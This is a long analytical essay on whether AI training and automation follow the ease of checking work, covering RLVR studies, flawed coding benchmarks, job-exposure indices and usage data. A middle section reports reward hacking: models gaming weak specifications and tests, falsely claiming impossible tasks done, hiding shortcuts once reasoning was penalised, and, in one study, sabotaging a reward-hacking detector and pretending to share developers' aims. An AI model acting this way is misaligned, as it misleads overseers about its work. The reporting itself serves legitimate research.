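Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 95% but drops B to 0. The average success rate per attempt rises from 6% to 47.5%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, though, the base model almost certainly solves both at least once, while the trained model solves only A.

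Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one line of reasoning was sound.

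Reliability is still very valuable. A user who can't check answers gets almost nothing from 256 attempts if only one is right, so training a model with an easy check matters most to these users.

The training seems to make a small, specific change to the model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used RLVR to raise a small model's success on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's next token (a word or part of one) only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain, bringing success to 18.4%. Using the base model's own first choice at those points brought it to only 14.7%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. At 256 attempts, the base model with substitutions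 solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model. The base model evidently had most of the ability already, but it didn't make the decisive choices unaided.

The best evidence for new ability comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the base model has seen. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within a length limit that left no room to apply the rules one at a time. On the two hardest groups of problems, the base model solved none in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, even though its training had included only easier ones, because it had built valid shortcuts such as turning "bae" straight into "a".

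Results conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models separate functions, withheld the combinations, and found that reinforcement learning could teach the combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite for chains of algebra problems. Models that knew only the separate skills did not improve at all, while models that had seen some two-part examples learned to do longer chains. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation that follows from the advantage formula. Models that could do every separate step still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training, and a modest number of worked combinations was enough for them to start improving.

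A model learns nothing from practicing a problem it never solves, but practicing easier problems can help it solve that one later. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a tiny model on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. More practice within that range never raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, raised it both there and on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model had scored almost nothing. This seems to explain the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of problem, where the base model had little left to learn.

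Evidence from more realistic tasks is thinner. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching documents. In each of two groups of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the base model had missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the base model had solved. They interpret this as an expansion of the model's abilities, but the numbers are small, and the model also gained three and lost three on mathematics problems, which the training left out. Length of training may matter too. *ProRL* reports that prolonged training uncovers strategies the base model misses even when sampled many times, though according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains faded after thousands of steps. Most of these experiments used models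 with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the much larger training runs at leading laboratories.

For verifier's law, the dispute means that the ease of training depends on the model's starting point as well as on the check. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, held the check fixed and changed the starting point. Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then added three rounds in which a stronger model supplied worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve, followed by more RLVR. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. The answers were just as easy to check in both cases, but under ordinary RLVR the models succeeded too rarely on the hardest problems to learn from them.

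## What goes wrong when a cheap check measures the wrong thing?

A check can be cheap to run without being any good. A test suite costs about the same to run whether its author thought of every important case or forgot half of them. The running cost, c in the formula F/n + c, is mostly computing time, while the meaning of a pass depends on what somebody put into the check beforehand. Most automatic checks measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what people care about. Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner could cheaply and accurately measure when the builder finished, but the finishing date gave no information about attention to detail.

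### How much passing work is right?

Suppose a model gets a hard task right in 1% of its attempts, and the check passes every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, all 100 right ones pass, and so do 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 595 passing attempts, or about 17%, are right, even though the check is correct on 95% of all attempts.

In general, if q is the success rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of passing work that is right is

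q / (q + (1 − q)f)

With f fixed at 5%, the result depends heavily on how hard the task is:

| Success rate (q) | Share of passing work that is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A check that works well on easy tasks can be nearly useless on hard ones, even though it costs the same to run. Developers run into this problem because they deliberately buy hard tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted success rates as low as 2%. At that rate, 29% of the work that passes a check with a 5% false-positive rate would be right. At a 1% success rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for 90% of passing work to be right.

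Random errors of this sort mainly slow training down, but errors that a model can repeat are worse. Suppose all 495 undeserved passes come from one trick, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Training rewards the trick as much as a real solution. If both become more common by the same factor until every attempt passes, the pass rate rises from 6% to 100%, while the share of right work rises from 1% to only 17%. Because accuracy has improved, the fault is harder to notice. The trick would probably spread faster than real solutions, since it may work on many tasks, whereas each task needs its own solution.

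### Passing the tests and getting merged

Software projects are a good place to look for this problem because they already use two kinds of check. Automatic tests run the code, and maintainers (the people in charge of a project) read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the main version.

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the best-known test of AI programming, uses only automatic checks. Its 500 tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the problem is gone and the rest of the program still works.

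*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, compares those tests with maintainers' decisions on pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

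The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR counted 68% as a full score. On that scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned style or project conventions, but other changes broke existing code or didn't fix the problem, which makes them false positives even for someone who only wants working code.

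The 68% figure shows a problem with replacing tests with human judgement. These maintainers rejected about a third of the work that their own projects had once accepted, whereas a test normally gives the same result every time. The models were also at a disadvantage in the comparison because they had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now.

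OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because many of the tests made the opposite error and rejected working solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned. Others tested for features that the description left out. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%.

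But the models had seen some of the answers, because the projects are public and AI developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original fixes, and Gemini could do it from a task's identification number alone. The two faults are worse together, because a test that requires a name the task description doesn't give fails a model that solves the problem independently and passes one that has memorized the published fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, so at high scores the benchmark was partly measuring memorization.

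OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Leading models' pass rates on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

### Grading what maintainers want

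Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to build the maintainers' standard into an automatic check. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks for the benchmark, along with the criteria they would use to decide whether to merge a solution. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Another requires the model's own tests to fail on the old, faulty code. A third limits how much of the project a change may touch, and a language model grades qualities such as readability. A solution that misses any essential criterion scores zero.

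One task was to write a new function that would handle every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same, so a test of the program's current behaviour passes. But if somebody later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new place.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, adds requirements that a competent programmer would infer without being told. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should fix both. Scores fell, and the models drew further apart:

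| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Drop from version 1.1, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best score of 49.1%, from Fable 5.2. These figures are weighted averages over many criteria, so 49.1% is not the share of tasks the model solved. Stricter standards don't explain the whole drop between versions, because the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average.

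### A proof of the wrong statement

Unlike tests, which try only some inputs, formal verification covers every input. But it proves only that the program meets its specification, so it can still check the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

In Tan's first training run on Dafny programs, the model exploited flaws in the specifications, and the verifier correctly accepted programs that met them. The specification for one task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the answer not be negative, so the model wrote a program that always returns 0. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, but its specification included a function that calculates that area, so the model's program just called the function.

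Tan found these shortcuts by reading the model's answers to five tasks, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from them. The reported rise from 2.2% to 58.1% is in average reward, which included some credit for programs that compiled but failed verification. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful and whose solutions weren't trivial. On these, the average reward peaked at 24.7% and fell to 9.7% by the end of training.

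The figures in the later rise from 9.7% to 31.1% come from two different models. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 9.7% with one attempt per task, and a model with 30 billion parameters scored 31.1% with up to four. The larger model solved 5.4% of tasks before training, so its rise to 31.1% is the better measure of what training achieved.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Tan's model may have had no way to distinguish a weak specification from the real request. In other cases of reward hacking, the instructions make the user's intent clear and the model games the check anyway. Researchers can measure this by giving models impossible tasks, where the only honest response is to report failure.

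*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two such figures from the developers' own evaluations. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. The two evaluations measured different things, so the figures can't be used to compare the models' honesty. They also don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, where most requests are possible.

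Newer models have improved on at least one related measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model could pass this test and still misreport its work, however. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a news report that OpenAI's tests found the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline doesn't name the comparison model, so this is weak evidence.

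Developers can penalise cheating, but the penalty needs its own check, which can also measure the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty was based on talk of shortcuts, so the fall in open discussion did not mean that the model took fewer. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

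Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that optimisation concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 pieces of work, and a reviewer catches 80. Training then removes nine-tenths of the errors the reviewer can catch and none of the others. The total falls from 100 to 28, but the reviewer now catches only 8 of those 28. The work is better than before, and the review has gone from finding 80% of the errors to finding 29%. (The same pressure applies when people hand out the rewards, since a model can learn to persuade them.)

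### Does hacking spread to other behaviour?

In the examples so far, a bad check has led to bad work on the task being checked. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere.

Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, such as making a program exit with the code for "success" before any test can fail. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from the company's own training, chosen because those tricks worked on them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It did worse on tests for behaviour such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims.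 When asked to work on code from the researchers' own project, it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking 12% of the time.

After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

One surprising remedy was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, so its code was no better, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with bad conduct in general, so learning to cheat leads them to misbehave in other ways, and that permission breaks this association.

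The researchers set out to make cheating likely, so the study shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often it does in normal training. If it's common, a check that misses cheating does harm beyond the bad work it lets through.

### What repair adds to the cost

Most of these checks failed in ways that people found and could fix, usually with hidden tests, several different measures and audits.

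Hiding tests stops a model from reading them and writing code to suit them, but it doesn't make the tests more thorough. SWE-bench Verified hid its tests, and the maintainers in METR's study still objected to about half of the code that passed. During training, a model can also learn from the rewards alone what a hidden test accepts.

Adding a second check that measures something different can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two such checks that each pass 5% of wrong work would together pass 0.25%, and in the earlier example the share of passing work that is right would rise from 17% to 80%. If the second check instead passes half of the wrong work that the first one passed, the share rises only to 29%. Two test suites by the same author, or two graders built on the same language model, may well miss the same errors.

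Audits work best on common tricks. If 5% of passing work uses a particular trick, a random sample of 60 passing pieces will include at least one case about 95% of the time. Auditors can also look for flaws in the check before anyone uses it. For FrontierCode, each task's author played a lazy or hostile programmer and tried to get a passing score with bad work, then wrote an unusual but valid solution to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, although elsewhere they use the same figure for errors of both kinds. Cutting false positives by 81% would raise the 17% in the example to about 52%.

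This took the maintainers more than 40 hours per task. At the median wages in GDPval, about $54 an hour, that work costs over $2,100 per task, slightly above the usual price range for a training task, and leading open-source developers probably charge more. Over a thousand attempts, it adds about $2.10 to each check. Auditing 1% of the attempts at GDPval's $86 per review adds another 86 cents. The total of about $3 per check is three times that of the $1,000 task in the earlier example, but a small fraction of the $86 it would cost to have a person review each attempt.

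AI is making some of this work easier. OpenAI used AI agents to look for flaws in SWE-Bench Pro, and an agent auditing FrontierCode 2.0 found a security hole in a project's published code. However, OpenAI's agents were worse than human reviewers at finding tests that were too weak, the fault that matters most here. The reviewers identified such tests in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

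Repaired checks also need replacing. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and Cognition replaced the first FrontierCode with a harder version in under five months. If a check has to be rebuilt every few months, F must be paid each time and spread over fewer uses.

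## Has automation followed the ease of checking?

Testing whether organisations first automate the work that is easiest to check requires ranking the same tasks by how easy they are to check and by how much of each machines now do. There is little data for the first ranking. GDPval has review times for 220 tasks, whereas O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists about 18,000. Most studies therefore use a proxy for ease of checking or leave it out.

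### Which jobs could AI learn?

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, offer the nearest substitute, the RL Feasibility Index. They had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate 17,951 O*NET tasks by how feasible it would be to train AI on each one with reinforcement learning. Any task that needs a human body scored zero, which ruled out 43.9% of them. The model gave each of the others a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

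- Verification: can a program settle whether the result is right, or would experts dispute it?
- Simulability: how cheaply can a developer copy the setting in software?
- Observability: is the necessary information available in digital form?
- Variability: how much does the task differ from one occasion to the next?
- Decision depth: how long is the chain of decisions that depend on one another?
- Feedback: how soon, and in how much detail, does the learner find out how it did?
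- Tool access: can software do the task without clicking through menus?
- Tangibility: does the task leave a product that someone can grade separately?

The index is the average of the eight scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100

Verification therefore counts for one-eighth of the total score, so a task with the worst verification score could still reach 87.5 out of 100. The scores tend to rise and fall together, with a single factor accounting for 69% of their variation. This makes it hard to tell whether a high-scoring task is trainable because it is easy to check or because it is easy to simulate. Feedback also overlaps with the cost of checking, since that cost includes waiting.

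Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, closely followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and hotel maids. Difficulty of checking doesn't explain these zeros, since anyone can see whether a room is clean.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with one published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, which measures whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Across all occupations, the correlation is 0.91. With physical tasks excluded, it falls to 0.38, and to −0.10 against a version scored by human raters. Most of the agreement across all occupations came from manual work, which scores low on both indices. Within desk work, the indices differ on editors, writers and physicists, whose work AI can speed up but whose results are hard to verify or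 simulate.

Two other language models produced nearly the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97. That shows the scores are stable, but three models with the same instructions could make the same mistake. The models were also told to allow for methods that might arrive within five years, so the scores are partly forecasts.

The index measures how trainable a task looks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared it with observed automation, so it does not show whether easily checked work has been automated first.

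### What people use AI for

Usage records give more direct evidence. Anthropic (2026) classified conversations with Claude for the June edition of its Economic Index and found that computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of use but only 4% of American employment. This fits the claim that automation follows ease of checking, since code often comes with tests. But the high share could also reflect that programming is fully digital and well paid, and that programmers have published a lot of code for models to learn from.

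Outside the company's dedicated coding tool, code and other technical work make up only about a sixth of conversations. Explanations account for 17%, documents and reports for 15%, and personal or practical guidance for 11%. Most of these have no automatic check. Explanations can be hard for the user to check too, because a person who asks for one usually doesn't know the answer.

Anthropic also rated how much each request left to Claude's judgement. Calculations and translations scored near the bottom, while apps, games and presentations scored near the top. The scale reflects how many choices a task leaves open, and a sum leaves none. The low score for calculations therefore doesn't count against the claim, even though a calculation is easier to check than a presentation. The scale doesn't record whether anyone checked the result. The five measures that Anthropic (2026) introduced in the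 January edition, which cover skills, complexity, autonomy, success and purpose, don't record this either.

Other studies have similar gaps. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) found that the most heavily used O*NET task has about 800 times the median task's share of conversations. Many of the tasks people bring to AI score high for complexity and decision-making and low for routine. But these traits are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell which of them matters, and the paper does not report ease of checking.

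AI use may also follow how people spend their time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, and Anthropic estimated that it took 27.6% of their working time. These shares are close enough that ease of checking isn't needed to explain the difference.

A record of use also doesn't show that a worker relies on the output, as *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) points out. That paper looks instead at how people configure AI agents on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This is better evidence of delegation, but it mostly concerns software, so it can't show much about work that is hard to check. Nor does it follow that people check the work they delegate. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical staff at the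 company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to testing an outcome. It scores 19,265 task statements by how much they involve carrying out work rather than judging it. If machines take over execution and leave evaluation to people, occupations heavy in execution should shrink fastest in the sectors that adopt AI most. They did between 2022 and 2025 when the paper measured adoption by the share of firms in a sector that had used AI in 2017. The pattern disappeared when the paper weighted adoption by employment, and the data cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other software. Even a clear result would show who keeps their job, not whether easily checked tasks were automated first.

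### How well AI does ordinary work

Performance tests don't measure whether people choose to delegate work to AI, but they allow comparisons between kinds of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
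|---|---|---|
| Typical work | research and writing | multimedia |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Origin of the tasks | experts wrote them | clients paid for them |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Both scores are the share of tasks on which human judges thought the AI's work was at least as good as a professional's. The Remote Labor Index uses projects whose results a person can judge by looking or listening. AI did far worse on these projects than on GDPval's reports, though it should have done better if ease of checking were decisive.

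Difficulty with professional design software is a likelier explanation than the longer projects. In a July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. By then the best score had reached 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5.

The update also shows that these projects are harder to check than they look. For one job, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D model to notice the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older AI models. That judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.25%. The comparison with GDPval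 is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than it first seems, because a quick look at this work produces many false positives.

An easy, reliable check isn't enough for AI to succeed at a task either. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* consists of 122 professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, from 55 branches of industry. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, 45.9%, and several other recent models score above 40%. However, people who build benchmarks look for tasks that models fail, so a middling score on one is weak evidence about checkable work in general.

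The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), in which people with relevant job experience rated AI answers to more than 3,000 O*NET tasks that involve text. An answer succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in late 2025. The average success rate ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

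Mertens and colleagues describe this as a rising tide because AI improved across a wide range of tasks at about the same time. This fits poorly with a strong version of verifier's law, under which progress should be concentrated where checking is easy. The finding isn't decisive, because they didn't score the tasks for ease of checking, and progress may have been uneven in a way their categories hide. Their measure also depends on what a rater notices while reading. Lawyers may have given lower marks because AI is worse at legal work, or because lawyers read more suspiciously.

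### Cases that don't seem to fit

Machine translation, chatbots and image generators all became popular before developers trained such systems with automatic rewards. Defenders of the thesis that automation follows ease of checking usually reply that the buyer can check the result at a glance. This is true of a picture, and the thesis does depend largely on how easily the buyer can check.

Ease of checking explains the automation of translation less well. Someone who reads only English can tell whether an English translation is fluent, but not whether the translator left out a "not". Someone translating into a language they can't read can't even judge the fluency. People probably use machine translation anyway because most mistakes in a menu or a holiday email do little harm. In the earlier inequalities, L is too small to justify V. Early machine translation is therefore better evidence for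 the importance of tolerating errors than of checking for them. Translation systems also had plenty of data to learn from, because human translators had produced huge collections of the same text in two languages.

In drug discovery, a model can suggest a molecule in seconds, but it takes years of clinical trials to find out whether the molecule helps patients. These slow checks don't keep the work of proposing molecules in human hands, because a chemist's proposal has to go through the same trials.

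Suppose a trial costs 10,000, a human proposal costs 100 and a machine's costs 1, and one proposal in ten succeeds whoever makes it. The cost per successful drug is:

- human proposals: (100 + 10,000) / 0.10 = 101,000
- machine proposals: (1 + 10,000) / 0.10 = 100,010

The machine is still cheaper than the chemist, but only by 1%. If its success rate were 11%, it would save 10%, and if it were 9%, it would cost more than the chemist. Automation can still go ahead when people's work needs the same expensive check as the machine's, but the check makes the quality of the proposals matter far more than their price. It also limits how much faster new drugs arrive, since the trials take as long as before.

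### Data as a rival explanation

Perhaps machines first take over the work that leaves the most records to learn from. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which this happens. Each task goes to people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply. Doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it, so they then do more of it.

When data from one task is useless for every other task, the extent of automation depends on σ and η. σ measures how readily the economy can substitute one task's output for another's, and η measures how strongly extra data raises a machine's productivity. Machines end up doing almost everything if σ ≤ 1/η, but automation can stop part-way if σ > 1/η.

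An example shows why. Say that productivity grows with the square root of the data, so that η = 0.5 and the threshold is σ = 2. Machines already do two tasks, A and B, and have four times as much data on A. They are therefore twice as productive at A, which makes A's output half as expensive. How much more of A people then buy depends on σ:

- With σ = 1, the economy produces twice as much of A as of B. A gains new data twice as fast, but it already had four times as much, so B catches up in relative terms.
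- With σ = 3, the economy produces eight times as much of A, and A's lead keeps growing.

In the second case, capital keeps moving to tasks that already have plenty of data, and people may keep doing the tasks with little data indefinitely.

Data from one task can also help with another. For example, practice at summarising contracts can improve summaries of medical notes. If chains of such links connect every pair of tasks, the model predicts full automation in the long run for any values of σ and η. A closely linked core of tasks may be automated quickly, and the rest of the economy only later, once useful data reaches it.

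Automating the last tasks is slow in any case. Unless the stock of capital grows, the share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power of time. For example, if that share were inversely proportional to time and took ten years to fall to 10%, it would take a hundred years to fall to 1%. People would keep the last tasks, even those that machines could do, because people would do them more cheaply.

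None of these results depends on how hard output is to check. The model predicts that tasks with abundant records will be automated early, which fits both translation and programming. But it is a theory, and its conditions on σ and η don't identify which real occupations will be automated first.

Abundant data may also be less of a rival explanation than it seems, because easy checking may help produce it. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink read Farboodi and colleagues as arguing that verifiability and frequent rewards largely determine how much useful training data a task produces. For example, a model can learn much more from a million recorded sales calls if each record shows whether the customer bought anything.

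An index that gives data a larger role makes one different prediction, about management. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scores tasks on data abundance, tacit knowledge and two other traits, and finds management among the most exposed occupations, whereas the RL Feasibility Index finds executives the least exposed level of seniority. Anthropic's June figures fit the RL Feasibility Index better, at least for now, since management makes up 7% of American employment but only 4% of Claude sessions. Managers made up 23% of the people in Anthropic's survey, so they evidently use Claude, but mostly for work other than management. These figures cover one company's product and one group of occupations, and managers may keep their own work for reasons other than the difficulty of checking, such as the trust of the people they manage.

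### Access, errors and demand

Some work is easy to check but awkward for software to access. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack, which is part of a publishing job that takes a person about two hours. Anyone can check the result by comparing two pages, but Claude struggled to copy the text at all, and ChatGPT's agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Epoch's piece also cites evidence that the tasks agents can complete, measured by how long they take a person, are 40 to 100 times shorter when the agent has to work by looking at a screen than in METR's main tests. Agents have improved since February, when the writer tried this, but their trouble then plainly didn't come from the work being hard to check.

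The same test showed a risk that would not exist in a training environment. At one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Tolerance of error matters here for the same reason as in translation. Air traffic controllers score above the median on the RL Feasibility Index because their work has clear outcomes and quick feedback from instruments. But the index doesn't account for the fact that a mistake can kill hundreds of people. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, argue that liability, regulation and physical safety restrain adoption, and they rate 2,087 work activities for both risk and technical feasibility. Their ratings also come from language models. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), people familiar with each occupation instead said how accurate its visual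 tasks need to be. Their answers are better evidence about L, but they cover only visual tasks.

This explanation is hard to separate from the cost of checking because, by the earlier inequalities, that cost prevents automation only where errors are expensive. A study that ignored how expensive errors are (L) might therefore find that the cost of checking has no effect on average, even if it fully determines what gets automated in aviation.

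Demand may explain much of the attention that AI developers give to programming. Epoch AI reports about 1.7 million American software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs, with median pay of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives a wage bill of roughly $226 billion for software and $25 billion for writing. An AI developer choosing between them would have good reason to start with software even if prose were just as easy to grade.

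Demand also helps explain why a high score on the RL Feasibility Index may not lead to automation soon. Some of the highest-scoring occupations are poorly paid, so the savings from automating them may not cover the cost of building a training environment.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

Programming can't show whether automation has followed the ease of checking, because every explanation predicts that programming would be automated early. The useful cases are those where the explanations make different predictions, such as work that is digital and well recorded but hard to judge, or work that is easy to judge but leaves few records.

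Researchers could start by using the RL Feasibility Index's public task-level scores and Anthropic's published usage figures to test whether verification scores predict later growth in use among tasks that score similarly on the other traits. This would be difficult because the traits are correlated. If the other traits predicted 80% of the variation in verification scores, the test would need about five times as many tasks to reach the precision it would have if verification were unrelated to them. It would also need separate measures of wages and the consequences of errors, and the verification scores would still be a language model's estimates.

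It would be better to observe changes that affect one trait and leave the others alone:

| Change | Explanation that predicts more delegation |
|---|---|
| A new tool halves the time needed to review machine drafts | cost of checking |
| Developers obtain many more records of the work | data |
| An old program gets an interface that AI can use | digital access |
| An insurer agrees to pay for errors | tolerance of error |
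| Clients order much more of the same work | demand |

A large company could run the first of these as an experiment by giving the review tool to a random half of its teams and keeping the AI model the same for all of them. If the cost of checking holds back automation, the teams with the tool should hand more work to the AI.

The company would have to record how often people check as well as how much they delegate. Take the earlier example with H = 100, G = 2 and p = 0.8, and suppose the tool lowers the cost of a check by 40. A team for which an undetected error costs 1,000 and a check used to cost 90 switches from human work to checked machine work. A second team, for which an undetected error costs only 300 and a check used to cost 50, was already using the machine without checking. It starts to check, but delegates no more than before. An experiment that measured only delegation would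 miss this change, even though the tool cuts the average cost of the second team's work from 62 to 32.

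## What does mathematics show about nearly free checking?

Mathematics is close to such an experiment, though it lacks a control group. Expert readers can take months or years to check whether a long proof is correct. A computer can now do this in minutes if someone has written the proof in a suitable formal language.

A program that does this is called a proof assistant, and the one most mathematicians use is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result they use.

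### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People could do this by hand in theory, but in practice there are too many steps.

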